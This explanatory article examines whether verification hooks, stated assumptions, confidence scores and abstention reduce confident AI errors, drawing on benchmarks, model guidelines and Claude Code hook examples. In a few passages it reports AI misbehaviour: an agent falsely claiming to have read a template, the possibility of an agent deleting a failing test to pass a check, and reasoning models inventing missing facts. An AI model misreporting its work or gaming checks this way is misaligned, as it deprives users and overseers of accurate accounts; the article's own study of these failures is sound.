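# Verification Hooks and Uncertainty Statements: Do They Reduce Confident Errors in AI Outputs?

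## What the practices are and how they could reduce errors

Large language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent text whether or not it is true, so an invented court case can sound as confident as a correct sum. Developers and users can try to limit the damage in two broad ways. They can add a verification hook, which is something attached to an output that triggers a check or makes one easier, such as a link to a source. They can also require the system to state its assumptions and how sure it is. Both practices are easy to request, but both can fail, since a user may ignore the link and a model may report high confidence in a falsehood. Either practice could reduce harmful errors by changing what the model gets wrong or what the user catches, and each effect needs its own evidence.

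### The basic terms

A confident error, which OpenAI calls a hallucination, is a false statement given without any sign that it may be false. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and it gave three different titles, all wrong. A wrong answer with an honest warning is still an error, but not a confident one.

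An uncertainty statement is a phrase, number or mark that indicates how likely all or part of an answer is to be right. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give "I'm not sure" and "I'm 70% sure" as examples. A coloured highlight over a doubtful figure is another. A stated assumption is something the system took for granted in order to answer, written out so that the user can correct it, as in "I took 'last quarter' to mean July to September." Abstention means declining to answer, such as by replying "I don't know" to a question about a stranger's birthday. A system's coverage is the share of questions it answers.

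Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated assistant states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how much higher confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. An assistant discriminates well if it reports 90% confidence on the sums it gets right and 60% on the sums it gets wrong. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity and often measure it by the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 when confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones and 1 when it separates them perfectly. Steyvers and Peters report an AUC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on multiple-choice questions.

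A system can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. An assistant that gets 70 questions in 100 right and puts "70% sure" on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. Another assistant might put 95% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one. Its scores are far too high on the wrong answers, yet a user who learned that 95% meant right and 90% meant wrong could sort the answers without a mistake. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads users to misread the score, while a score with zero discrimination gives them no information about which answers are right. Poor calibration is also easier to fix. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) notes that developers can often rescale confidence scores after the fact, whereas better discrimination typically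 requires changes to the model's architecture or training.

### What counts as a verification hook

"Verification hook" has no settled definition. Programmers use the term, or something close to it, when working with coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on their own. In Agentic Coding Guide's *Verification Hooks*, the hooks are checks, such as the project's tests, that the agent should run before it reports a task done. They are written in an instruction file, so the agent can in principle skip them. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, uses "hook" more strictly, for a command that the surrounding software runs at a fixed point whether or not the model chooses to. In one of the guide's examples, a hook checks that the tests pass before the agent may stop. By default, though, Claude Code overrides such a hook after it has blocked the agent eight times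 in a row with no tool use in between. Schmitt (2026) describes much the same arrangement under the name "test hook" in *What are test hooks in AI-native development?*, written for the software-testing company CircleCI.

Researchers have built stricter verification hooks. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a hook passes the agent's finished edits to Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. The workflow records the result as proved only if every hook accepts it. Otherwise, the workflow returns the attempt to the agent with the error.

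The same idea applies to written answers, where there is usually no test to run. The forum post *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* proposes that an assistant find a primary source, answer with an exact quotation, name the author and label its own inferences, while a small, cheap model confirms that the quotation matches the original. Broadly defined, a verification hook is anything attached to an AI output or workflow that triggers a check or makes one easier. A hook can be written, such as a spreadsheet total shown with its formula, or automatic, such as a test suite that blocks faulty code without a reader having to act.

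### One answer in three forms

Suppose that a customer uploads a services contract and asks an assistant how to get out of it. (The contract and the answers are fictitious.) The bare answer is:

> You can end the contract with 30 days' notice.

If that is wrong, the customer has no way of seeing it from the answer. The next version adds a warning:

> You can end the contract with 30 days' notice. AI can make mistakes, so please verify this.

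The warning would fit any answer on any subject. It might send a careful customer back to the contract, but the whole labour of finding the right clause remains, and the customer has no more reason to check this answer than any other. Compare a version with some content in it:

> Clause 14.2 reads: "After the Initial Term, either party may end this Agreement on thirty days' written notice." Under that wording, you can end the contract with 30 days' notice. I assumed no later amendment changes the clause. I could not confirm that the Initial Term is over, because the schedule with the start date is missing from the file.

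Here the customer can find clause 14.2 and compare the wording, ask whether anyone signed an amendment, and look up the start date. The answer is most likely to be wrong about the start date, which the assistant has marked.

This version can still be wrong. The assistant may have made up the quotation, but a customer can catch that by opening the contract, as can a simple program that searches the file for the quoted sentence. Omissions are harder to catch. If clause 22 imposes a heavy fee for leaving early, the assistant can quote clause 14.2 accurately and still give the customer bad advice. A neatly documented answer might even make the customer less likely to read the rest of the contract.

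*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of recorded conversations, distinguishes features of an answer that are easy to confuse. A four-way version of its scheme fits the contract case.

| Feature | In the contract case | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectable evidence | Clause 14.2, quoted with its number | Something to open and compare with the claim |
| Unsourced attribution | "Under standard legal practice, 30 days is enough." | An appeal to authority, with nothing to open |
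| Uncertainty wording | "30 days is probably enough." | A hint about the odds, if the model's confidence discriminates |
| Invitation to check | "Ask a lawyer before you give notice." | A suggested step, with all the work still to do |

Inspectable evidence helps only if the user checks it. A linked page may not support the claim, and the user finds that out only by opening it. Unsourced attribution is the most misleading of the four, because it sounds like evidence but gives the user no way to check it.

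### Two routes to fewer errors

A practice can work on the model, so that fewer wrong answers reach the user, or on the user, who then stops more of the wrong answers that do arrive. A hook that sends failing code back for repair works on the model's side, since the user never receives the rejected attempt. A quoted clause mostly works on the user's side. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

**surviving errors = e × (1 − c × d)**

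Here *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *c* is the chance that the user checks a wrong answer, and *d* is the chance that the check finds the error. Every error the user doesn't catch is a case of overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI answer. The formula leaves out underreliance, which means rejecting a correct one, and the time that checking takes.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. If *c* is 0.25 and *d* is 0.6, the user checks 25 of the wrong answers and finds the fault in 15, so 85 errors remain. If *c* rises to 0.6 and *d* stays the same, 64 remain.

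The rise in *c* doesn't require more checking. If a user checks 250 of the 1,000 answers at random, those will include about 25 of the 100 wrong ones, so *c* is about 0.25. If uncertainty marks direct the same 250 checks towards weaker answers, and these include 60 of the wrong ones, *c* rises to 0.6. This requires discrimination. The assistant that puts "70% sure" on every answer doesn't help the user choose which ones to check, however well calibrated it is.

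Evidence that the user can inspect should raise *d*, and it may also raise *c* if it makes checking quick enough to bother with. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers, describe this mechanism as making verification easier. In an example they borrow, a user who is told only that a maze has a way through must solve the maze to check the answer, while a user who is also shown a path only has to follow the line. They also warn that such measures can backfire, and the formula shows one way this could happen. If impressive-looking sources raise *d* to 0.9 but reassure users so much that *c* drops to 0.1, 91 of the 100 errors survive, up from 85 at the start. An experiment that measures only how well people check when told to is therefore weak evidence about the product of *c* and *d*.

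Confidence can also help a user who never opens a source. Li and Steyvers model a person who takes the AI's answer when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise keeps their own. With illustrative inputs, their formula gives a person who is right 60% of the time alone an accuracy of about 78% when working with an assistant that is right 70% of the time and has an AUC of 0.85. The same person reaches only about 75% with an assistant that is right 75% of the time but has an AUC of 0.6. The less accurate assistant helps more because its confidence is a better guide to when to ignore it. The model generously assumes that people know their own accuracy and choose the threshold perfectly. It also implies, importantly for the contract case, that a person with almost no chance of being right unaided should always defer to the AI, so how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong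 ones makes no difference to the final decision. Such a user needs a source or an expert.

### Abstention and the choice of denominator

With abstention, the model itself declines to answer some questions. If it declines 120 of the 1,000 questions, of which it would have got 40 wrong and 80 right, then 60 of its 880 remaining answers are wrong, or 6.8%. The user also loses 80 right answers. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, abstaining improves the total score only when a wrong answer loses more than two points. An error about a contract can easily be that harmful, though one in a pub quiz may not be.

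The gain from declining to answer also depends on how well the model can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. A model that declined 120 questions at random would on average withhold 12 wrong answers and 108 right ones. It would make fewer errors only because it answered fewer questions, and 10% of its remaining answers would still be wrong.

It therefore matters whether an error rate is a share of all questions asked, including those the model declined, or only of the questions it answered. In the invented case the two rates are close, at 6.0% and 6.8%, but they differ more when a model abstains often. OpenAI published figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26%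 wrong, which is about 54% of the answers it gave. A ranking by accuracy alone puts the older model slightly ahead, and OpenAI argues that such rankings reward guessing.

The newer model answered 26% of the questions wrongly, compared with 75% for the older model, a drop of almost two thirds. The improvement is much smaller as a share of answers given. The older model got 75 of its 99 answers wrong (76%) and the newer one got 26 of 48 wrong (54%), so on this test an answer from the newer model was still more likely to be wrong than right. The rate per question measures how often the system produces false statements, while the rate per answer is the relevant one for a user who already has an answer.

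## Verification practices in everyday work

Someone who doubts an answer can ask the assistant to help check it, which takes one more sentence in the prompt. Other practices take more preparation. A developer can design answers that are easy to compare with their sources, or have a program test the work before anyone sees it. Readers can also check for themselves or bring in a colleague or another AI.

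### Requests in the prompt

*A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (White et al., 2023) includes an early request of this kind, a reusable instruction called the Fact Check List. The user tells the model to add a list of the facts that would undermine its answer if they were false. The model does not verify these facts, but the user gets a short list to look up instead of having to find them in a page of prose.

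In *LLM verification*, the economist Cunningham (2025) recommends more generally that users ask for an answer and a way to verify it, much as programmers ask a model for a program and a set of tests.

A published ChatGPT conversation, *Verification Techniques for Hallucinations* (2026), contains a request that users can add to any exchange for the model to break its answer into claims, mark how certain each one is, pick the five most likely to be wrong and explain how to test them. The user tried it on the ChatGPT answer that had recommended it. ChatGPT gave medium-low certainty to its claim that the suggested prompts were the best because it had never tested them, which was a fair correction. However, it also took back the phrase "highest effectiveness", which appears in the user's question but not in the published answer. It then proposed a revised request that labels each claim "verified",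 "likely" or "uncertain". The risk is that a model can label a claim "verified" without ever looking it up.

| Request | What it can bring to light | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List the facts to check | A false date, name or figure, once somebody looks it up | Facts left off the list, and bad reasoning from true facts |
| Name the assumptions | A misread question, such as the wrong currency or year | Assumptions that the model doesn't recognise as assumptions |
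| Mark doubtful claims | Errors in claims about which the model has low confidence | Falsehoods that the model rates as certain |
| Say what would prove the answer wrong | A one-sided argument, or a conclusion that ignores an obvious test | Plain factual slips, and anything that nobody goes on to test |

These requests mostly work by directing the user's checks, and they can leave the answer itself exactly as wrong as before.

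### What developers ask of their models

Requests in a prompt help only users who think to make them. Developers can make similar requests the default by including them in the documents that describe how their models should behave.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had two relevant rules, "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Express uncertainty", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Both were guidelines, which are weak defaults that the context of a conversation can override. The rule against lying ranked higher. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) treated stated uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. It also asked the model to consider which of its actions depended heavily on assumptions about the user's goals. An August 2026 update clarified how models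 should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

OpenAI reorganised its AI model guidelines on 29 October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, under the new version, models should be open about what they know and do not know. The guidelines also still cover assumptions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a user who has previously mentioned a preference for predictable hours wants help comparing job offers. The model may use that preference as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

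The new text also covers ambiguous requests. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz summarises the rule as covering the possible readings if the model can and asking for clarification as needed. In one of the document's examples, a user asks for chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy before it places the order. OpenAI marks both ignoring the allergy and telling the restaurant without asking as bad responses. Mowshowitz thinks the example is badly chosen, because pad thai normally comes with peanuts, but he agrees with the default.

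Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. It should also avoid excessive caveats and too many clarifying questions in simple tasks. A model told only to be cautious could hedge everything, and users would soon stop reading the hedges.

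A model that followed these documents perfectly would still make some confident errors. A rule about disclosing uncertainty can expose a weak guess, but it doesn't help when the model gives a wrong answer without detecting any uncertainty. Current models also don't follow the rules perfectly. CNA and Infobae both report that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the October text.

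### Outputs built for checking

If a model's account of its own doubts is unreliable, users need something to check its answer against. Many assistants already attach links, but *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, says that links are a nuisance to open and that people probably rarely do so. It proposes that assistants show readers the source passage directly and let them click the quotation to see the full document with the passage highlighted.

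The author has written a working version as a set of instructions for Claude. Each answer starts with a summary of under 100 characters, followed by a quotation of two to six sentences with the key parts in bold. The date, source name and, where possible, a link to the exact passage appear below the quotation. If Claude finds no reliable source, it must report this and may not guess at the wording.

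Matching a quotation to its source needs no judgement, so a program can do it. This check catches invented and altered wording but not a misleading choice of passage. Suppose a medical report reads "The treatment halved deaths in our first analysis. We have since withdrawn that analysis." A model could quote the first sentence accurately and the program would pass it. The expandable view is meant to reveal this kind of error, but only a reader who looks at the next sentence will notice it. Neither the program nor the view helps if the source is wrong.

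One commenter objected that the format suits only facts that somebody has already written down in a usable form. The author conceded this and agreed that people mostly want explanation and synthesis from these models. For such requests, the proposal adds more steps. The assistant may first answer quickly from memory while it searches for original sources. A second instance of the model then writes an explanation from those sources and checks that each claim has a source. When the stakes are high, a stronger model also looks for evidence for and against the claim, again in exact quotations. These steps require judgement, because a model must decide whether a passage supports a paraphrase. That is much harder than checking whether two strings of text match, and the model can be wrong.

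Copyright is a more practical obstacle. Another commenter reported that Claude's standing instructions on its website limited quotations to 15 words, far too few for the format. If the large developers keep such limits, quotation-first answers may remain a feature that outside programmers add.

Showing a calculation lets readers check a number, much as a quotation lets them check a claim about a source. Readers can't check "Sales rose 12%" from that sentence alone, but they can repeat the calculation in "sales rose from £500,000 to £560,000, and 60 ÷ 500 = 12%". This exposes arithmetic errors and the use of the wrong formula. It doesn't show whether £500,000 was the right starting figure, so readers still have to trace the inputs.

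Cunningham expects checking aids to spread well beyond quotations and sums. He predicts people will publish documents with a checklist of properties that AI models have verified. His sample checklist has rows for factual accuracy, logical consistency, novelty and readability, and columns for Claude, Gemini and GPT. Mathematicians already run AI-written proofs through Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and programmers run tests on AI-written code. Cunningham thinks legal memos will follow, with checks on whether the citations are accurate, as will tax returns, with checks on whether they satisfy each tax rule.

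He supports this with a simple model, which he describes as hasty. A person has *n* ideas or drafts of unknown value and can pay a cost *c* to learn the true value of any one of them. With the best search strategy, the expected result is:

**V = ∫₀^σ (1 − F(t)ⁿ) dt, where σ satisfies E[max(X − σ, 0)] = c**

Here *X* is the value of a draft, *F(t)* is the probability that a draft is worth at most *t*, and *σ* is the point at which one more check is just worth its cost. Lowering the cost of a check raises *σ*, and this matters more when the number of drafts, *n*, is large. Suppose a draft is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Cutting the cost of a check from 0.08 to 0.02 raises the expected result from 0.42 to 0.48 for someone with one draft, and from 0.59 to 0.76 for someone with five. AI makes drafts easier to produce, so on this model it also makes low-cost checking more valuable.

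The assumption that a check reveals the truth is weak. Lean nearly does so for formal proofs, but a tick from Claude beside "Factual claims are accurate" is another model's opinion. Cunningham expects AI verification to bring the largest benefits where checking now takes a lot of work, such as judging whether an academic paper is good. In those cases, readers would also find it hardest to tell whether the tick was deserved.

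### Automatic hooks in coding agents

Automatic checks are easiest to arrange in coding, because running a program often shows whether it works. In Claude Code, for example, a hook consists of an event that triggers it, an optional filter and the handler it runs. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than 30 events. The most relevant for checking are PreToolUse, which fires before the agent runs a command or edits a file; PostToolUse, which fires after such an action succeeds; and Stop, which fires when the agent finishes responding.

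In Anthropic's worked example, the agent tries to delete a folder with the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`. Claude Code pauses and sends a structured record of the tool's name and the full command to the handler, a small script. A filter confirms that this is a deletion command, and the script finds the dangerous `rm -rf` in it. The script returns "deny" with a reason. Claude Code blocks the command and shows the model the reason, so the model can try something else. If the command had been a harmless deletion, the script would have ended without a decision and Claude Code would have applied its ordinary permission rules.

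A Stop hook works on the finished response. According to Anthropic, its input includes the location of the session's transcript and a flag that helps the script avoid an endless loop. The script replies with an exit code, the number that a program returns when it ends. As Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, sets out, 0 lets the agent proceed and 2 blocks it. The following hook, adapted from BestHub's *Deep Dive into Claude Code Hooks*, keeps the agent working while the project's tests fail. The settings file contains:

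```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "Stop": [
      { "hooks": [
        { "type": "command",
          "command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/verify.sh",
          "args": [],
          "timeout": 120 }
      ] }
    ]
  }
}
```

The script `verify.sh` contains:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
cd "$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR"
if ! RESULT=$(npm test 2>&1); then
  echo "Tests failed. Fix these errors: $RESULT" >&2
  exit 2
fi
exit 0
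```

When the agent tries to finish, the script runs the tests with `npm test`. If any fail, it sends the error messages back and the agent has to continue. BestHub's original begins with a line that lets the agent stop if the loop flag is set. That prevents endless repairs, but it also lets the agent's second attempt to finish succeed without another test run. The version above leaves the line out and relies on Claude Code's eight-block limit. An agent that keeps using tools for unsuccessful repairs may not reach that limit for a long time.

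Such a hook catches only the faults that the tests cover, and it can't distinguish an agent that repaired the program from one that deleted the failing test. Hooks can also fail without anyone noticing. Exit code 1 is the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, but in Claude Code it blocks nothing, which Crosley calls the biggest trap in the system. The `if` setting, which narrows a hook to particular commands, works only on tool events, so a Stop hook that includes it never runs. To the user, a hook that never runs can look like one that always passes. Breaking a test on purpose is a sensible way to check that the hook blocks the agent when it should.

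Tests don't cover what the agent tells the user. 84EM's *How I Stopped My AI From Confidently Making Things Up* describes a web developer's attempt to check those statements. After Claude Code made a false claim about a template it had never opened, the developer added a Stop hook that sends each final message to a small model. The model looks for concrete claims, such as version numbers and prices, that are not marked as unverified and come with no sign that the agent read or ran anything. If it finds one, the agent must verify the claim or mark it as unverified before it can finish.

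The hook caught its first error within a day. The agent had reported that a project pinned an outside component to version 2.7.0, but the file pinned it to one exact copy of the code and mentioned 2.7.0 only in a comment. The difference matters for security because someone can later attach a version label to different code. This is one developer's account of one error, and 84EM acknowledges the hook's limits. The small model can't open files, so it checks only whether a claim looks sourced. It flags some true statements, and presumably it would also pass a false one that began with "I read the file and". A different type of hook starts a second agent that can open the files, but this takes longer and costs more.

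Many teams use written instructions instead of hooks, or alongside them. Agentic Coding Guide recommends that the agent list every command it ran, with the result, in its summary and provide screenshots from before and after any change to a program's appearance. An agent could misreport any of this, but a reviewer can rerun a listed command in seconds.

### Checks by people

Outside programming, a person usually has to do the checking. The most direct method is lateral search, which means leaving the answer to look for the claim elsewhere. This works well on invented or outdated facts, but badly on private matters with no public record and on errors that many websites have copied from one another.

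MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a guide for researchers, recommends going back to the original source whenever an AI has summarised a paper or described a funder's requirements. This catches citations to papers that do not exist. It also catches what the guide calls summary drift, in which the AI makes a real paper's findings sound more conclusive than they are. According to MIDAS, reading the abstract is usually enough to detect this drift. Checking sources won't reveal an important paper that the AI overlooked, so the guide suggests running the same search through a second tool.

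Few people check everything. MIDAS suggests verifying the 20 to 30% of citations that support the main argument and spot-checking the rest. It also proposes that researchers pick five citations from a recent piece of AI-assisted writing and compare each with its source. Five is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to rule out a moderate one. If one citation in ten is wrong, a random sample of five will include a bad one only about 41% of the time, and a 95% chance requires a sample of 29. Spot checks are therefore better for judging how careful a user needs to be than for confirming that a particular document has no bad citations.

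A second reader can catch errors that no search would turn up, such as a method that doesn't suit the data. According to MIDAS, a human expert is irreplaceable for important work like a grant application. But experts are slow and expensive, and they also miss things, particularly outside their field. The guide also recommends that researchers write down their own view before they consult an AI, so they can notice if the AI's wording has shifted their argument.

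Asking a second AI is a much easier way to check an answer. In *Verification Techniques for Hallucinations*, ChatGPT sorted 14 people's answers about how they check claims. Five mentioned asking another model and only one mentioned asking for sources, but the group is too small to show much about users in general. MIDAS advises putting the question to a different model or starting a fresh session, and asking what is wrong with the answer or missing from it. Disagreement between the two is a good reason to investigate, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because two models that learned the same false date from the same web pages will both repeat it.

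MIDAS also suggests keeping a record of what was checked, and its sample entry shows how a check can cover only one kind of mistake. In the sample, an AI screened 40 papers for relevance. The researchers read all 12 papers included in their review and threw out three more that the AI had wrongly called relevant. The entry mentions no check of the other 25. If the AI had wrongly rejected a relevant paper, this procedure would not have revealed it.

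In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu and colleagues (2024) observed 22 analysts checking an AI assistant's work with a tool that showed the assistant's code, a plain-language explanation, charts and interactive data tables. Some of the analysts' checks concerned the steps the assistant had taken, and others concerned the resulting data. These checks can catch different errors. Reading the code can reveal that the assistant averaged the wrong column even if the result looks reasonable, while looking through the table can reveal duplicated customers that aren't apparent from the code. An analyst who does both may still miss that the assistant answered a slightly different question from the one intended.

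## Experiments on models asked to state confidence or allowed to abstain

Researchers have tested how models respond when a prompt includes "How sure are you?" or "Say so if you don't know." The results are uneven, partly because common ways of testing models reward guessing.

### Why models guess

OpenAI's full paper on hallucination, led by Adam Kalai, traces guessing to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Producing only true statements is harder than sorting true statements from false ones, and even sorting is hard for facts such as birthdays, which, unlike spelling, follow no pattern a model can learn. Kalai and his co-authors calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage.

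Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers compare their models mainly on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. On such a test, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". The paper examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false details.

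Kalai and his co-authors propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). If the model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is:

**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)**

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists this penalty as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. A threshold of 0 removes the penalty and restores ordinary grading.

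The proposal depends on putting the threshold in the instructions. If examiners penalise errors without announcing the penalty, the best-scoring model depends on the penalty's size, because harsher penalties favour more cautious models. When the threshold is explicit, a single model can do well at every threshold by answering more questions at 0.5 than at 0.9. Examiners can then check whether its accuracy and error rates change as they should with the threshold, without asking it for a confidence score.

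This argument is about incentives, and it doesn't show that current models would respond correctly to a stated threshold. A looser instruction failed in one of the paper's examples. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

### Asking for a confidence score

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and give the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered physical puzzles, calculations, single words from well-known books and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

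The researchers graded the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and put 25% on every guess would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing at 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

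The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but accuracy figures help separate them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated with no discrimination, and its Brier score would have been 0.143. Its actual score was better, which is possible only if its average confidence was higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Its stated confidence could therefore have given users some information about which answers were likely to be right.

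Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the puzzles and the book questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Flash-Lite also gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, but newer models didn't always beat older ones.

Other tests of recent models are less encouraging. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering AI agents, covering models from six laboratories. The models routinely reported 90–100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence in that range for almost all its answers, so its scores could hardly help a user choose which answers to check. Claude Fable 5's scores were more widely spread.

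Weak models can be much worse at stating their confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that answered only 16–29% of a set of ten-option questions correctly, and all of them overstated their confidence. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.29 to 0.58 higher for their stated confidence than for the probabilities they assigned internally to their answers. But according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than internal probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. Neither measure is reliably better across models and tasks.

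Discrimination also depends heavily on the task. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), a Gemini model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.751 on medical exam questions, well above the 0.5 that uninformative scores would get. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a narrower task, judging a writer's age from a text. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or negatively related to it. The Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok models tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so a user who checked only their least confident answers would have caught fewer errors than one who checked the same number at random.

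A possible reason is that the scores reflect how firmly a model has settled on an answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered questions and then rated their answers in a separate step. The ratings followed commitment more closely than accuracy. A model that has firmly settled on a false date would then rate it highly.

Asking a model for a confidence score doesn't seem to change its answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its experiments on eight tasks without the request for confidence, and accuracy stayed the same. In the formula for surviving errors, the request doesn't change *e* and can help only by helping the user choose which answers to check.

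The tone of the prompt changed the model's stated confidence. Approval raised it the most, but criticism and even irrelevant remarks raised it too. They also weakened the link between stated confidence and the model's internal probabilities. Telling the model to make the two match had no significant effect. Neutral rewording seems to matter less. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave similar scores under two equivalent requests, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 across 100 questions.

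A model's stated confidence may be more useful when it changes little across repeated requests. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence* had models repeatedly rate confidence in the same answers, then tested whether adding these ratings improved a separate confidence measure based on the model's reasoning. For a Claude model on one general exam, the ratings typically varied by about 2 percentage points, and adding them raised the measure's AUC by 0.112. On a harder science exam, they varied by about 13 points and raised the AUC by only 0.006. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only six combinations of model and test.

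### Permission to say "I don't know"

When a model abstains, the user doesn't have to interpret a confidence score, but the model has to recognise which questions to decline. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false premises, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also made maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting information needed to solve them.

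The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model held back from a definite answer. Asking for clarification or explaining what was missing also counted as holding back. Another model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical dataset, and larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

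Training two models to reason step by step reduced their abstention by 24% on average, compared with the ordinary models they were built from. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer anyway. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models process) improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or fell.

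These results fit OpenAI's argument about incentives. In a separate comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues tracked abstention in one family of open models, Tülu 3, through its training. Abstention generally improved in the earlier stages but fell after the last, which rewarded only verifiably correct answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but did not state this in their answers.

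OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported an opposite result earlier, in 2024. On the SimpleQA test, the company's early reasoning models declined questions more often than its ordinary ones. The company suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise what it doesn't know. The results may differ because SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, whereas a reasoning model given a maths problem with a missing number can make the number up and then work through the rest.

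Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to the whole conversation, describing when a model should abstain. It raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision matters because a model could abstain everywhere it should by declining every question. On a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, a model that declines 60 of the unanswerable ones with 90% precision wrongly declines only about seven answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying weakness. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are well out of date.

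The wording of the option to abstain can also matter. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested image-reading models on increasingly foggy or murky pictures. Accuracy fell to chance, but three models remained highly confident. An option to abstain that named the reason worked better, as the models chose it more often as their accuracy fell. Some chose a plain "I don't know" much less often. However, when the option named the reason, one small model also abstained on most of the clear pictures.

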